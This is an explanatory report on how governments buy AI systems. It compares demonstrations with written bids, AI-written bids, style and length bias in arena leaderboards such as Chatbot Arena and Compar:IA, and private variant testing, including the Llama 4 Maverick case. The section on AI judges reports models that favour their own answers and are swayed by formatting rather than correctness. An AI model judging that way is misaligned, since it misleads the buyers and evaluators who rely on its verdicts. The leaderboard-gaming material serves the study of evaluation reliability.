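18F reviewed the agreement three years later and found mixed results. It credited the agreement with building trust between vendors and agencies, and with several useful products, including a way to buy Christmas tree permits online. But 18F had hoped to go from inviting bids to starting work in under four weeks, and awards still took 90 to 120 days. Several of the smaller orders attracted only a couple of bids, and some firms in the pool never bid at all. The pool was also short of people skilled in user research, so 18F had to supply its own staff or coach the vendors' teams. The original plan included separate pools for different skills, but the General Services Administration awarded only one, for software development.

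The Department of Homeland Security's Procurement Innovation Lab, which helps officials try new purchasing methods, also began in 2015. Its founder, Soraya Correa, told Federal News Network that the department had found ways to judge a proposal's technical merit "by demonstration, or by conducting a test". The lab's first large purchase took just under 80 days instead of the projected six months. The Department of Commerce set up a similar lab.

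| Purchases | Time to award | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Nine orders from the agile pool (18F) | 90–120 days | None reported |
| 34 Homeland Security lab projects, fiscal 2021 (HSToday) | 138 days on average (31 to 673) | Up to 56.5% below the government's estimate |
| Two earlier Homeland Security IT purchases (HSToday) | 42 and 57 days | $13 million and $45 million below estimate |
| Ten Commerce lab projects (Department of Commerce) | 74 days on average | 16% overall |

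These results are hard to credit to demonstrations because the labs used many methods at once. Commerce averaged 12 new techniques per project. At Homeland Security in 2021, the two most popular techniques were rating bids by how confident evaluators were in them and having evaluators agree on a verdict on the spot. Each was used in 30 projects. The two fast IT purchases began by asking vendors to certify their own qualifications, which is closer to a written bid than to a test.

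The legal record is more encouraging for officials who might fear that losing bidders could easily challenge a US federal award based on a live presentation. Of the 34 Homeland Security projects, 20 drew no protest. Only two protests had led the department to take corrective action, and three were still pending.

These figures cover speed, price and protests, so they support the claim that demonstrations are practical. They don't show whether demonstrations pick more reliable systems, because they don't measure how well the products worked after purchase. There is also no available group of similar purchases decided on written bids alone to compare them with.

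Defence departments go further, and sometimes pay two or more firms to build working prototypes before choosing one. The best-known recent case is the contest between Boeing's X-32 and Lockheed Martin's X-35 aircraft, which Lockheed won in 2001. The Pentagon learned far more from flying both aircraft than it could have from two proposals. But the production version of the winner, the F-35, arrived years late and well over its original budget, because the prototypes didn't have to carry the full combat systems or come off a production line. A government that pays for the prototypes also loses the signal a firm would send by spending its own money, so it has to rely on the test itself.

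An agency can make the promises in a written bid part of the contract, including how the vendor will protect personal data, who will do the work and what the vendor will pay if the system fails. An impressive answer in a meeting creates no such obligation unless someone writes it down. Agencies can ask for both, and a demonstration together with a written bid that confirms what the panel saw is more useful than either alone.

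Some AI purchases involve neither demonstrations nor leaderboards. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), by the UK campaign group Good Law Project, uses data from a procurement research firm to identify more than 280 public-sector AI deals signed without a competitive process since Labour came to power. Even a short contest between prepared demonstrations lets officials see a second product.

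### AI-written bids

The case for demonstrations over written bids is stronger now that vendors write bids with AI. Anil Chaudhry, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation, said in October 2026 that a request that used to draw about ten responses now drew 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us". *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports the remark and describes several companies that sell tools for drafting such responses. The figure is one official's estimate and covers both early market research and formal bids, but Chaudhry described the problem as government-wide.

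The economics of signalling explain why vendors keep submitting so many bids. A vendor that expects to make $80,000 from a contract can justify spending up to $8,000 on a bid if it has a one in ten chance of winning. With 500 bidders and equal chances, the limit falls to $160. A limit that low would once have deterred nearly everyone, but a chatbot can now draft a passable bid for less.

More bids don't necessarily lead to worse choices. Under the bell-curve model used earlier, the best of 500 draws lies about 3.04 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. If written bids had a correlation of 0.3 with reliability when there were ten, the agency would do at least as well with 500 as long as the correlation stayed above about 0.15. This assumes that the extra 490 vendors are as good as the original ten, which is doubtful when bidding costs so little. It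 also ignores reading time, which at two hours per bid rises from 20 hours to 1,000.

The correlation has probably fallen too. A well-organised bid used to show at least that a vendor had competent people and was willing to assign them to the job. Federal News Network's *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a commentary piece, argues that good written proposals are becoming a minimum expectation rather than an advantage. Immigration and Customs Enforcement seems to agree. According to Wilkinson, it recently asked vendors how to tell "genuine, demonstrated hands-on capability" from AI-generated responses.

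Agencies are also considering using AI to read bids. The Defense Department said in a 2026 request for proposals that officials might use AI to summarise bids and flag strengths and weaknesses, with people making every final decision. Michael Brewer, a lawyer quoted by Wilkinson, warned that such a tool might misstate details that matter to the award. Vendors would also have to write for the software, since a bid would need a favourable AI assessment before a person read it closely.

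Research funders face the same sort of problem. Smith (2026), in *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds*, reports that grant applications have risen 57% since 2022. The US National Institutes of Health and China's science ministry now bar applications that AI has substantially developed, while European funders require applicants to disclose its use. A ban depends on funders recognising AI writing or applicants admitting to it. An agency that asks for a demonstration doesn't need to know who wrote the bid.

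But AI has also made prototypes easier to produce. In 2015, a firm showed some ability by building working software from a public dataset within a few weeks. With current coding tools, a much weaker firm could probably submit something similar, so a prototype built out of the panel's sight is becoming weaker evidence of ability, as the written bid is. A live task that the panel sets on the day is harder to prepare for, but writing a good one takes officials who know the work well, and they still see each system perform only a few times.

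## Do voters reward presentation apart from correctness?

An arena records which answer a person chose but not why, so a vote for a longer answer doesn't show whether it won by being thorough or by looking thorough. The usual way to separate the two is style control, which adjusts ratings for length and formatting.

### How style control works

The method comes from *Does style matter?*, an August 2024 analysis by LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena. Users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

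For each vote, LMSYS counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in both answers, along with the headers, bold passages and lists. It then took the difference between the two counts as a share of their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Finally, it rescaled each difference to have a standard deviation of 1 and added them all to the Bradley-Terry model:

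$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here β is a model's strength, which is its arena rating on a different scale (one unit of β is about 174 rating points). z_f is the rescaled difference in a style feature f, such as length, and γ_f is the weight of that feature. A single fit estimates the strengths and weights together. If every γ_f is zero, this is the ordinary arena formula.

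LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 ≈ 1.28). Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56% of votes instead of 50%. If a model's answers averaged that much longer than its rivals', style control would lower its rating by roughly 43 points.

When Arena adjusted its rankings for response length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. This adjustment, called style control, has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025.

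The votes can't establish whether a style weight measures the effect of adding length or bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer. Suppose no voter cares about length, but careful answers tend to be longer and also tend to win. Length would still get a positive weight, and style control would then penalise models for being careful. LMSYS gave a similar example, in which an answer to a reasoning question is longer and better because it sets out its steps.

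The weights also depend on which other features the calculation includes. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS adjusted only for formatting, and 0.031 when it also adjusted for length. The method can correct only for features that someone has counted, so counting headers and bold text doesn't correct for a confident tone.

### Votes on the French government's arena

The largest recent test uses votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government opened to the public in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes in which the voter picked a winner. The votes were on French-language conversations and covered 116 models. For each vote, the researchers reconstructed the text on the screen at the time, so nothing written later could affect the result.

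They added emoji, code blocks, readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary to the features LMSYS had measured. For each feature, the table shows how much the odds of winning increase when an answer is one standard deviation above its rival, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
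| Bold text | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headers | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% (not significant) | 2.4% |
| Length | | | 8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | 16.8% |

Most of the formatting figures shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to have more bold text, headers and lists, so the figure for each feature alone partly reflects the others. The last column uses the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. On those same votes, the figure for bold text falls from 20.4% to 11.0%. The link is modest for a single vote. Between two equally strong models, 19% higher odds means winning about 54% of the time, and 11% higher odds means about 53%.

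Length mattered most when answers were short. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer ones. This is roughly consistent with people wanting a complete answer and caring less about extra words after that, rather than simply preferring length, since that preference would not fade so quickly.

Bold text had a much weaker link with votes in longer conversations. It went with 30.1% higher odds of winning the vote when the voter had seen only one exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds after two or more. Adjusted for length and language, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The link between varied vocabulary and votes hardly changed, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Voters who see more of a model may rely less on how its answers look, which would be encouraging for buyers who can run a longer trial. However, only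 11% of the votes came from longer conversations, and voters chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The link also varied by subject and task, so voters do not seem to reward bold text wherever they see it. It was strongest for politics and government, at 63.7%, and for law, at 43.9%, though estimates for the smaller subjects have wide margins of error. For translation, where bold text has little use, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

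These modest links can still change a ranking a lot. Adjusting for everything moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, although the ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.93. Many models have such similar ratings that losing a few points can move one down many places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live Compar:IA site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, so an agency buying the top-ranked model would choose a different product depending on that setting.

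### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

Zilinskas and colleagues found that removing the effect of style from voters' rankings did not bring them closer to the rankings from seven benchmarks that do not involve voters. If voters' liking for style were only a bias, it should have. They measured closeness by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

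| Benchmark | Models matched | No adjustment | Formatting adjusted | Everything adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (combines many tests) | 38 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, including three not shown here. None of the differences was large enough to rule out chance. The fully adjusted ranking correlated better than the raw ranking on just one benchmark, Aider Polyglot, which had only ten matching models. The Epoch comparison didn't include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, two of the models that moved furthest on the live site.

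The French data do not show whether style is a bias or part of quality. Models that voters like tend to use more formatting (correlation 0.60), which could mean that formatting wins votes or that better models organise their answers better. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, since the difference between them at least shows how much a model's position depends on presentation. Even a clear result would be of limited value to the benefits agency, because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve hard problems, and the agency needs to know how often a model gets ordinary cases right.

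A much smaller arena gave a similar result. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat assistant from the same starting model. People then compared the assistants at a conference in San Francisco and online. The rank correlation between the assistants' benchmark results and their ratings was 0.73 before style control and 0.72 after.

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes in this arena. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The ratings came from 795 votes, because the researchers left out conversations in which the assistants searched the web. Before the ratings were adjusted for style, a reference assistant trained by the chip company NVIDIA led the best agent-trained one by 1,182 points to 1,161. Afterward, they were almost level, at 1,094 and 1,095. The adjustment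 also shrank the gap between the best and worst agent-trained assistants from 365 points to 208.

Style control raised the lowest-rated assistant's score by 91 points, but it still came last. A fifth of its answers were under 150 characters, or about two sentences, so voters may have had good reason to want more. The assistant that scored highest on a competition mathematics exam, well ahead of NVIDIA's, ranked eighth of the ten with voters. It reasoned at such length that it sometimes ran out of space and had to stop and give a final answer.

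RSI Arena ran a second round after the agents had trained their models further on the first round's votes. The style weights from the two rounds are quite different, although the researchers calculated both the same way.

| Feature | LMSYS, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
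| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Each round had about a thousand votes or fewer, so some of this is noise, and the assistants had changed too. But an arena that corrects for style using weights from last year or from another site could easily correct for the wrong things.

Careless or uneducated voters probably don't fully explain the preference for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival arena limited to verified users, 89% of whom have a college degree. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that users may take the wait as a sign of more careful work, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

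### Checking the facts in the answers

Another approach is to check whether the answers people vote for are true. Arena began doing this in July 2026 with an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy. It samples votes at random and breaks both answers in each vote into individual claims. It keeps claims that can be checked on the web, such as "the current president of the US is 82 years old", and drops opinions, such as a judgment of his performance. AI search agents then estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena corrects those estimates using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

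The answer whose claims are more likely to be true on average wins the factual comparison, and a bigger gap counts as a more decisive win. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the result is a tie when they are broadly true and a loss for that answer when they are not. Arena then looks for the ratings that minimise

$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

where each L measures how badly the ratings fit one kind of result, and w is the weight on facts, which Arena sets at 25% by default. (The full version has a small extra term that keeps ratings from becoming extreme.)

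Arena has checked more than two million claims this way. In ordinary text conversations, answers averaged five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster, which would make the actual share lower. Accuracy varied only slightly by field, but it was lowest on legal and government questions. The benefits agency works in that field, and on the French site, bold text was most strongly linked with votes in law and politics.

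As the weight on facts increases, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rise or hold steady, while Claude and Google's Gemini models fall or hold steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 drop sharply. Most of the models voters like best lose points. That alone does not show that voters reward falsehood, because when two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one will usually be closer to average on the other.

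Arena found only a slight tendency for models with more votes to be more factual, so a buyer who picks the most popular model should expect little extra accuracy. Arena did not publish how often voters chose the less factual of two answers, which would be the most direct measure. The nearest equivalent comes from Jung and colleagues, who found that voters picked the wrong answer over the right one 26% of the time on mathematics questions.

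Arena writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do" because communicating well is part of a chat assistant's job. It worries that a stylish answer may hide errors, and argues that measuring the errors directly is better than using style as a proxy for them. This seems right, but the measure covers only claims that someone can look up. For example, a letter telling an applicant that she does not qualify may state every rule correctly but apply the wrong one to her.

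Surge AI reviewed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The losing answer correctly stated that the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. Surge blames voters who skim for two seconds and pick whatever is long, confident and heavily formatted. It also cites a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for the leaderboard.

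Surge sells evaluation services that compete with Arena's, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, and a 52% disagreement rate is implausibly high for a representative sample. Surge would have disagreed with about half the votes if voters had chosen by coin toss, so the figure, taken at face value, would mean that the votes contain no information. That is hard to reconcile with how well voters did on the mathematics questions. Surge may have counted ties as disagreements or looked at unusually close contests.

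The two-second explanation doesn't fit RSI Arena's results well either. RSI Arena excluded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers, and the remaining voters spotted a deliberately off-topic answer in 100 of 102 checks. They still chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

### Experiments that change only the presentation

Experiments can separate the effect of presentation from that of correctness, which arena votes cannot, by giving people the same content in different forms. Wu and Aji (2023) planted faults in answers and found that people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had bad grammar. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that people noticed fewer factual errors when the tone was more assertive.

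Recent work on confidence supports the second finding. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 210 people saw the record of a puzzle where one partner tells another where to put a piece. They judged the second partner's reply and decided whether to accept the move. Most of the moves were wrong.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|
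| A generic message | 78.3% |
| A message describing the move | 57.1% |
| A hedged message | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 30.1% |

Hedged wording brought people's judgments almost as close to the truth as seeing the board did. It also helped them tell right moves from wrong ones better than the generic message did, so they had not just become suspicious of everything. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra detail in the hedged messages. When the hedging was based on the system's own estimate of its uncertainty, people still accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, so the benefit depends on hedging in the right places.

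A cleaner design changes only the words that express confidence, such as "might" and "definitely". *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses this design and cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone increased people's trust even in wrong answers. This effect is more worrying for the benefits agency than a preference for bold text, because a vendor could remove the hedging from its assistant in an afternoon, and the panel would probably then accept more of its mistakes.

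Word choice has a much smaller effect. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people chose between versions of a text, one of which contained more of the words that AI models overuse. They preferred that version 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word "nuanced", perhaps because they had learned to associate the word with AI. Some kinds of polish may therefore lose their appeal once enough people recognise them.

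Polish appears to help most when the content is already good. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred research summaries written by a person and edited by an AI, compared with 27–28% each for summaries written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. Some readers praised the edited versions for balancing clarity with technical depth, while others complained that summaries had no figures to support their conclusions. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also found that people tended to prefer AI-polished scientific texts, mostly because they were clearer and more exciting. But readers preferred the human original for a substantial share of texts, and they disagreed about which version seemed more trustworthy.

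These experiments used puzzles and scientific prose, and none took place on an arena. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas take otherwise identical answers and randomly add or remove formatting, which would show how much of the link between formatting and votes is causal. LMSYS said in 2024 it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

### Whether AI judges share these tastes

Developers and buyers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers, because it is faster and cheaper than asking people. In July 2026, Arena added automatic scores to its leaderboards to rate new models before enough votes arrive. It trained the scoring model on millions of its own votes and reports that the model predicts people's choices 8–10% more accurately than leading general-purpose models do. A model trained to imitate voters will also learn their preference for length and formatting,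 unless someone corrects for it.

General-purpose models seem to choose longer answers slightly more often than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve AI judges with human annotators on about 2,200 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the people 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer about equally often when the two answers were of similar length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The longer answers may also have contained more information, so the preference may not be for length alone.

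Tests with controlled pairs suggest that formatting is a bigger problem than length. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five AI judges and found that their strongest bias was usually a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Three of the five preferred answers with added padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the concise version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found no length bias in one of its four judges, so a buyer can choose a judge that avoids this bias.

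In a preprint, researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers to see whether AI judges would change their verdicts. GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they turned answers into comprehensive lists, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026). Making the tone more professional reversed 15.4% of verdicts on average across the judges. The researchers used cases in which human assessors had unanimously disagreed with an AI judge, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

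Using several AI judges does not solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. The five best judges in the *PRIMEAPE* study agreed with one another more than with people. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong about the same pair 69% of the time, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Asking judges to explain their verdicts does not help much either. When a verdict was wrong, the judge's written explanation usually made a coherent case for it, which could easily persuade a busy official.

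Unlike human voters, AI judges may also favor their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. For example, if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, that model acting as judge would choose them 68% of the time. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Each placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. Even judges whose answers were among the weakest did this.

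Not everyone agrees that this is favouritism. A judge that rates its own answers highly may be scoring them correctly, or may be responding to features that any judge would rate highly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for other differences between the answers. Even before those controls, the ten judges varied widely. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 scored their own work clearly higher than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 scored its own clearly lower. Comparing a judge with people or other judges, as Arena and the medical study did, accounts for the possibility that its answers really are better, but not for every difference in preference.

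The cause matters less to a buyer than the result. If the benefits agency used a vendor's model to score a contest the vendor had entered, the losing bidder would have good grounds to complain. Using a model from a company that is not bidding would help, but the agency would still need people who know the rules to check a sample of the model's verdicts.

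## Does private testing inflate leaderboard scores?

A developer that wants to rank higher on an arena can train its model to please voters, or it can test several versions and publish only the one voters like best. Researchers call the second method best-of-N selection, where N is the number of versions tested. Arenas let developers enter private variants, which are unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, and see the results before deciding what to release.

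In spring 2025, Singh and colleagues argued that private testing had biased Chatbot Arena (now Arena) in favour of a few large companies. The site's operators replied that any bias was small and soon disappeared.

### What the critics found

Chatbot Arena published no list of private variants, so Singh and colleagues searched for them. From January to March 2025, their software visited the site about 150 times a day and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. The arena discards votes in which a model's answer reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images. The researchers found none from academic labs.

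These counts are estimates, because models don't always identify themselves correctly. Some of the arena's own experimental models claimed to be ChatGPT.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the arena, and they entered two pairs of its models. The models in one pair were identical, which the researchers did not tell the operators. The other pair was two checkpoints, or saved versions, of one model, both of which had been serious candidates for release.

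| Models entered | Lower score | Higher score | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 4 |
| Two different checkpoints of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 9 |

The paper's simulations are harder to rely on. Its May 2025 text gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should raise the best score. The appendix repeats the 50-point figure, so the 100-point figure may be left over from an earlier draft. Singh and colleagues gave no figure for the simulated gain in their abstract or slides for NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, though the slides still included the experiment with Cohere's models.

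### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (2025) disputes several of the paper's claims, but not the count of 27 variants. It argues that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap between them was noise. It also objects that the paper's simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the critics had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. LMArena ran its own simulation using real arena data and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The gain shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

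On fairness, LMArena replied that any developer could test as many variants as it liked, if the site had room. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. Small developers may therefore not have known they had the option.

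The operators are right about the identical copies. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about 27% of the time. But voters probably did prefer one of the two different checkpoints. The checkpoints' margins also overlapped, though overlapping margins do not prove that two scores are the same. If the checkpoints had been equally popular, a gap of 38 points or more would have occurred only about 3% of the time.

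### How much luck can add

A rating is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it carries a random error. On the β scale used for style control, n votes between evenly matched models give a standard error, the typical size of that error, of 2/√n. In rating points, that becomes

$$\text{standard error in points} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This comes to about 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires, and about 6 after 3,000. The formula assumes the opponents' ratings are known exactly, so real errors may be somewhat larger.

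Suppose a developer tests 27 identical variants. They all deserve the same rating, but some will score higher by chance. The highest of 27 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 2.0, so we can expect the top-scoring variant's rating to be about two standard errors too high. The table gives the expected overstatement in points.

| Votes per variant | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
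|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

The two sides nearly agree on the size of this effect. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues estimate 17.7 points in their appendix, using an approximation that runs high for so few variants. The operators put it at 11 and the table shows 14, so all three figures are well below 100.

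Few users would notice a 22-point advantage, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Cohere's identical copies scored only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them.

New votes remove this kind of error because the variant that got lucky the first time is no more likely than the others to get lucky again. If the site adds new votes to the old ones, a variant that scores 13 points too high after 3,000 votes will score about 6 points too high after 3,000 more, and about 1 point too high after 27,000 more. If the site counts only the new votes, the bias disappears at once. The new score will still have random error, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

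### Choosing the variant that voters prefer

Real variants are rarely identical. They may differ in their training data or in the last stages of training, so voters will like some more than others. A developer that publishes the highest-scoring variant then benefits from that difference as well as from luck.

If the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the winner's apparent lead over the average variant divides as follows.

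| Votes per variant | Apparent lead | Due to luck | Due to voters' real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 42 | 4 | 38 |

The 20-point spread is an assumption, which Singh and colleagues also use in an example. Cohere's two checkpoints are consistent with it, but one pair isn't enough to establish it. Whatever the true spread is, more votes will remove the inflation due to luck but not the inflation due to the spread.

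The arena's operators regard the rest as a benefit. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, they object that the critics' simulation mixes up the two parts, and write that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". The Decoder, a German AI news site, quotes them making the broader argument that it is positive if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

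This defence works if votes measure what buyers need. In that case, a benefits agency gains when a vendor tests 27 versions of its assistant and sells the agency the one voters prefer. If votes correlate at 0.3 with reliability among those versions, the chosen version will be about 0.6 standard deviations more reliable than the average one. If the correlation is −0.3, it will be about 0.6 standard deviations less reliable, and no number of fresh votes will reveal the problem, because voters will still prefer that version.

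The correlation may be weaker among variants of one model than among models in general, because variants usually share most of their training and may differ more in tone and layout than in knowledge. An arena could then be poor at choosing between two versions of the same model even if it can reliably rank strong models above weak ones. However, Singh and colleagues describe final candidates that each do better on different tasks, and arena scores might reflect some of those differences.

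An overall score may also hide a lot of disagreement among voters. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 arena comparisons and found that nearly two-thirds of the decisive votes cancelled out. The variant with the best overall score may therefore be the wrong choice for many voters.

Unequal testing is a problem even when every vote is sound. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer whose models were slightly weaker on average but which could test several and publish the best. It overtook a stronger developer that could enter only one. The published variant may really be the one people prefer, so a buyer who wants the better product is not necessarily misled. But the ranking is a poor guide to which company builds better models, and it rewards companies for making more attempts.

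### Llama 4 Maverick

All of this assumes that the developer releases the version that voters rated. Meta did not do so with Llama 4 Maverick, which it released for anyone to download in April 2025. Meta advertised an arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the score belonged to a different version, listed on the arena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta said in its announcement that this was an experimental chat version, but did not make it available to download.

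Users soon noticed that the arena version wrote longer answers with many more emoji than the one they had downloaded. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the arena added it.

Meta told The Verge, a technology news site, that it experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that it had optimised the experimental version for chat. A Meta executive denied that the company had trained its models on test questions. The arena's operators said that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and changed their rules.

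Luck does not explain the difference between second and 32nd place. The experimental Maverick scored 1067, with a margin of error of about 8 points, in a later example ranking that accompanied *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating software. (The example uses a different baseline, so its scores are not comparable with 1417.) That still placed it between xAI's Grok 3 preview and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Voters did like the experimental version, so more votes would not have corrected the impression Meta's announcement gave.

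The episode is good evidence that leaderboards influence what companies build. Meta thought a high arena rank was worth making a special version of its model, and that version placed second. The episode is weaker evidence about reliability, because neither version's rank measures how often it made mistakes. The downloadable version might have been the better choice for a programmer who wanted short answers, but buyers could not learn from the second-place score how people would rate it.

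### How often the top model is the best

A leaderboard can overstate the winner's ability even if every developer enters only one model, because the top score, like the best of several demonstrations, is usually due partly to luck.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks and re-ranked all the models on each one. They then calculated how far the winner's score on each sample exceeded its score on the whole benchmark, and scaled the excess down because the samples had fewer tasks.

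On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models tied for first place with a score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In the repeated samples, the two leaders came first only 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place model came first 26.4% of the time. The method could not clearly separate the top 13 models.

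The correction also worked when tested on other tasks. The test used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to score that winner again. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, estimates that the reported winner is truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The estimate uses data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks freely available models by test scores. A list would need 8 to 35 models to have a 95% chance of including the best one. A simulated version of Chatbot Arena had the same kind of instability.

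If one model's true arena rating is 5 points higher than another's and each has 3,000 votes, the better model will come first only about 71% of the time. Adding more close rivals makes it even less likely that the best model will come first.

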